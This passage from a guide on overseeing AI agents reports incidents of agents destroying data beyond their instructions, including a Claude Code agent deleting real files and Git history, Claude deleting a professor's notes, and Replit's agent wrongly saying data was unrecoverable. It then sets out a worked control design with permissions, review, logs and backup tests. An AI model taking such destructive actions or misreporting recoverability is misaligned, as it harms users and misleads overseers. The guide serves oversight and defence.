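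A September 2026 incident, not independently verified, illustrates how separation can fail. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a developer told a Claude Code agent to modify only a test copy of some files. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds, apparently because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. It also wiped the project's local Git history. Cross recommends using Git to recover files, but that works only if a copy of the history is stored somewhere the agent cannot write.

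Operators can test most of these measures before an accident. For example, an engineer can test a permission by logging in with the agent's key and trying to delete a dummy record from the live system.

Staged release limits damage only if somebody notices the fault. If a bad update goes to 1% of users and the company stops it there, the damage is roughly 1% of what a full release would have caused. A small first stage protects well against a crash but poorly against a slight decline in quality, like the first of Anthropic's 2025 faults.

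### A professor's notes and a television series

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. According to his post on X, reproduced in the Polish news article *„Masz prawo być zły”* (PC Format, 2026), Claude deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus while he was at lunch. He came back to a message in which Claude admitted deleting the files by accident and said they could not be restored.

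Baude recovered the deleted files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude may have been right that the copies on his computer were unrecoverable. But Replit's agent had also told Lemkin, wrongly, that recovery was impossible, so users should check with the storage service before believing an agent that says data can't be recovered.

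Cross specifies that the files were recovered from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. A synchronised folder alone is not a backup, because Dropbox normally repeats a deletion on every connected device. The version history makes the deletion reversible for a time. Neither the model nor the interface Baude used is public, so it is unclear whether narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

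The television case is less clear. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second series of *The Challenge Sverige* until 2027 after the finished edit disappeared. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) dates the loss to five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the cause was an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had given access to the server. According to the summary of that report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown at first and said it did not know about the AI claim.

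Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could put the series together again.

Human error is the better-supported explanation for the deleted edit for now, because it is backed by a named executive and an investigation, while the AI claim rests on anonymous sources. Both accounts lack important details. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that no reports explained what the agent's job on the server was. In its quoted statements, TV4 does not explain who deleted the edit or how.

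The disputed cause of the deletion makes little difference to how a backup should be designed. Baude had a working copy in Dropbox, although he may never have thought of it as protection against an AI agent. The series had a backup, but it failed when the producers needed it. Restoring one finished episode as a test could have revealed the problem while the edit still existed.

### When to replace human approval with an automated check

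In Anthropic's study, the automated check missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But an operator who responds by letting the agent attempt eight times as many risky actions will have about as many uncaught errors as before.

An automated check is most useful for decisions that are frequent, similar to one another, and possible to judge from information inside the system, such as whether a command affects files outside the project. It is less useful when the decision depends on information outside the system, such as a phone call in which a customer may have asked to close an account.

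When a new check replaces a reviewer, people become overconfident in the check instead if nobody measures how often it fails. Lovable's security scan, for example, could reassure the owner of an exposed app. An operator needs to measure how many dangerous actions a check allows and how many harmless ones it blocks in the operator's own kind of work, because a supplier's average may not apply.

Automated checks can also fail more consistently than people do. A tired reviewer may miss a dangerous command one day and stop it the next, but an automated check that misjudges the command will probably do so every time. Attackers can exploit this by practising on the same product beforehand. Fixed rules, such as a ban on deletions in the live database, are easier to verify than a model's judgement because engineers can read and test them. However, such a ban also blocks legitimate deletions.

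*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people examine many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. An automated check can take over much of the real-time work, but people then have to review samples of what it allowed, which is systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must assign oversight explicitly and train people for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

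### A worked design for a customer database

Suppose a company has 50,000 customer records and wants an agent to correct contact details, merge duplicates and handle requests to close accounts. The figures below are invented starting points that the company would adjust after measuring its own errors.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Work in a test copy that contains invented customers | Runs freely |
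| Read the live records that a task requires, except bank details | Runs freely |
| Correct one customer's address or phone number at their request | Runs freely, up to 200 records a day |
| Merge duplicates or change more than 20 records at once | Needs review, then starts with 1% of the affected records for a day |
| Close an account or delete a record | Needs review, then stays reversible for 14 days |
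| Change bank details or export data | Needs review by someone who has confirmed the request with the customer or manager |
| Change backups, logs or its own permissions | The agent's account has no right to do this |

The agent's instructions describe these rules, but other software enforces them. The database rejects forbidden actions. Database permissions don't usually include a daily limit, so a small program between the agent and the database counts changes and holds back those that need review. The computer where the agent runs stores no key with wider rights.

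The daily limit caps the damage from actions that nobody reviews. If an employee audits a sample of them every Friday, an error that starts on Monday can affect at most 1,000 records, or 2% of the total, before the audit. The system keeps the old values, so the company can restore the records, but the company cannot recall a letter already sent to the wrong address.

#### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer handles about 20 items a day and has three minutes for each, so the work takes about an hour. For a possible duplicate, the screen shows the two records side by side, and the reviewer marks them as the same customer or different customers before seeing the agent's proposal. This adds a step, but a wrong merge could show one customer's orders to another.

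For a bulk change, the screen shows the number of records affected, the request that led to the change, the last date the company can reverse it, and 50 randomly chosen records before and after the change. If 5% of the changes are wrong, a sample of 10 would include at least one wrong change only 40% of the time, compared with 92% for a sample of 50. A separate program draws the sample directly from the data, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistakes.

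#### What the log contains

The log records every action with the old and new values, the request that prompted it and the account used. For reviews, it also records the decision, the time taken and which evidence the reviewer opened. The agent can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Because the log contains personal data, the company limits who can read it and deletes entries after a fixed period.

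#### How the company learns that review has stopped working

Each week the company plants five errors among the reviewer's 100 items. One such error might merge the records of two people who have the same name but different birthdays. Suppose the reviewer normally catches 80% of the planted errors, or 16 of the 20 planted over four weeks. The company investigates if the reviewer catches 12 or fewer in a four-week period.

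| Actual catch rate | Chance of 12 or fewer in four weeks |
|---|---|
| 80% (normal) | 3% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% |

The planted-error test would probably reveal a collapse in the reviewer's attention within a month, but it would often miss a modest decline. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A second employee therefore re-examines 50 randomly chosen approved items each month, using the original data and without seeing the first reviewer's notes. A fall in the time spent per item is also a useful early warning, although an experienced reviewer may simply have become faster.

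If reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors than before, the company pauses bulk changes and deletions, lets single corrections continue, and then looks for the cause. Reviewers who open the evidence but still miss errors may need a clearer screen or more knowledge of the subject. Those who have stopped opening it may have too many items to review or too little reason to expect an error.

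Once a month, an engineer tests the backup by restoring it to a separate server, counting the records and comparing a sample with the live database. The backup is stored in a different account, so neither the agent nor the reviewer can delete it by mistake.
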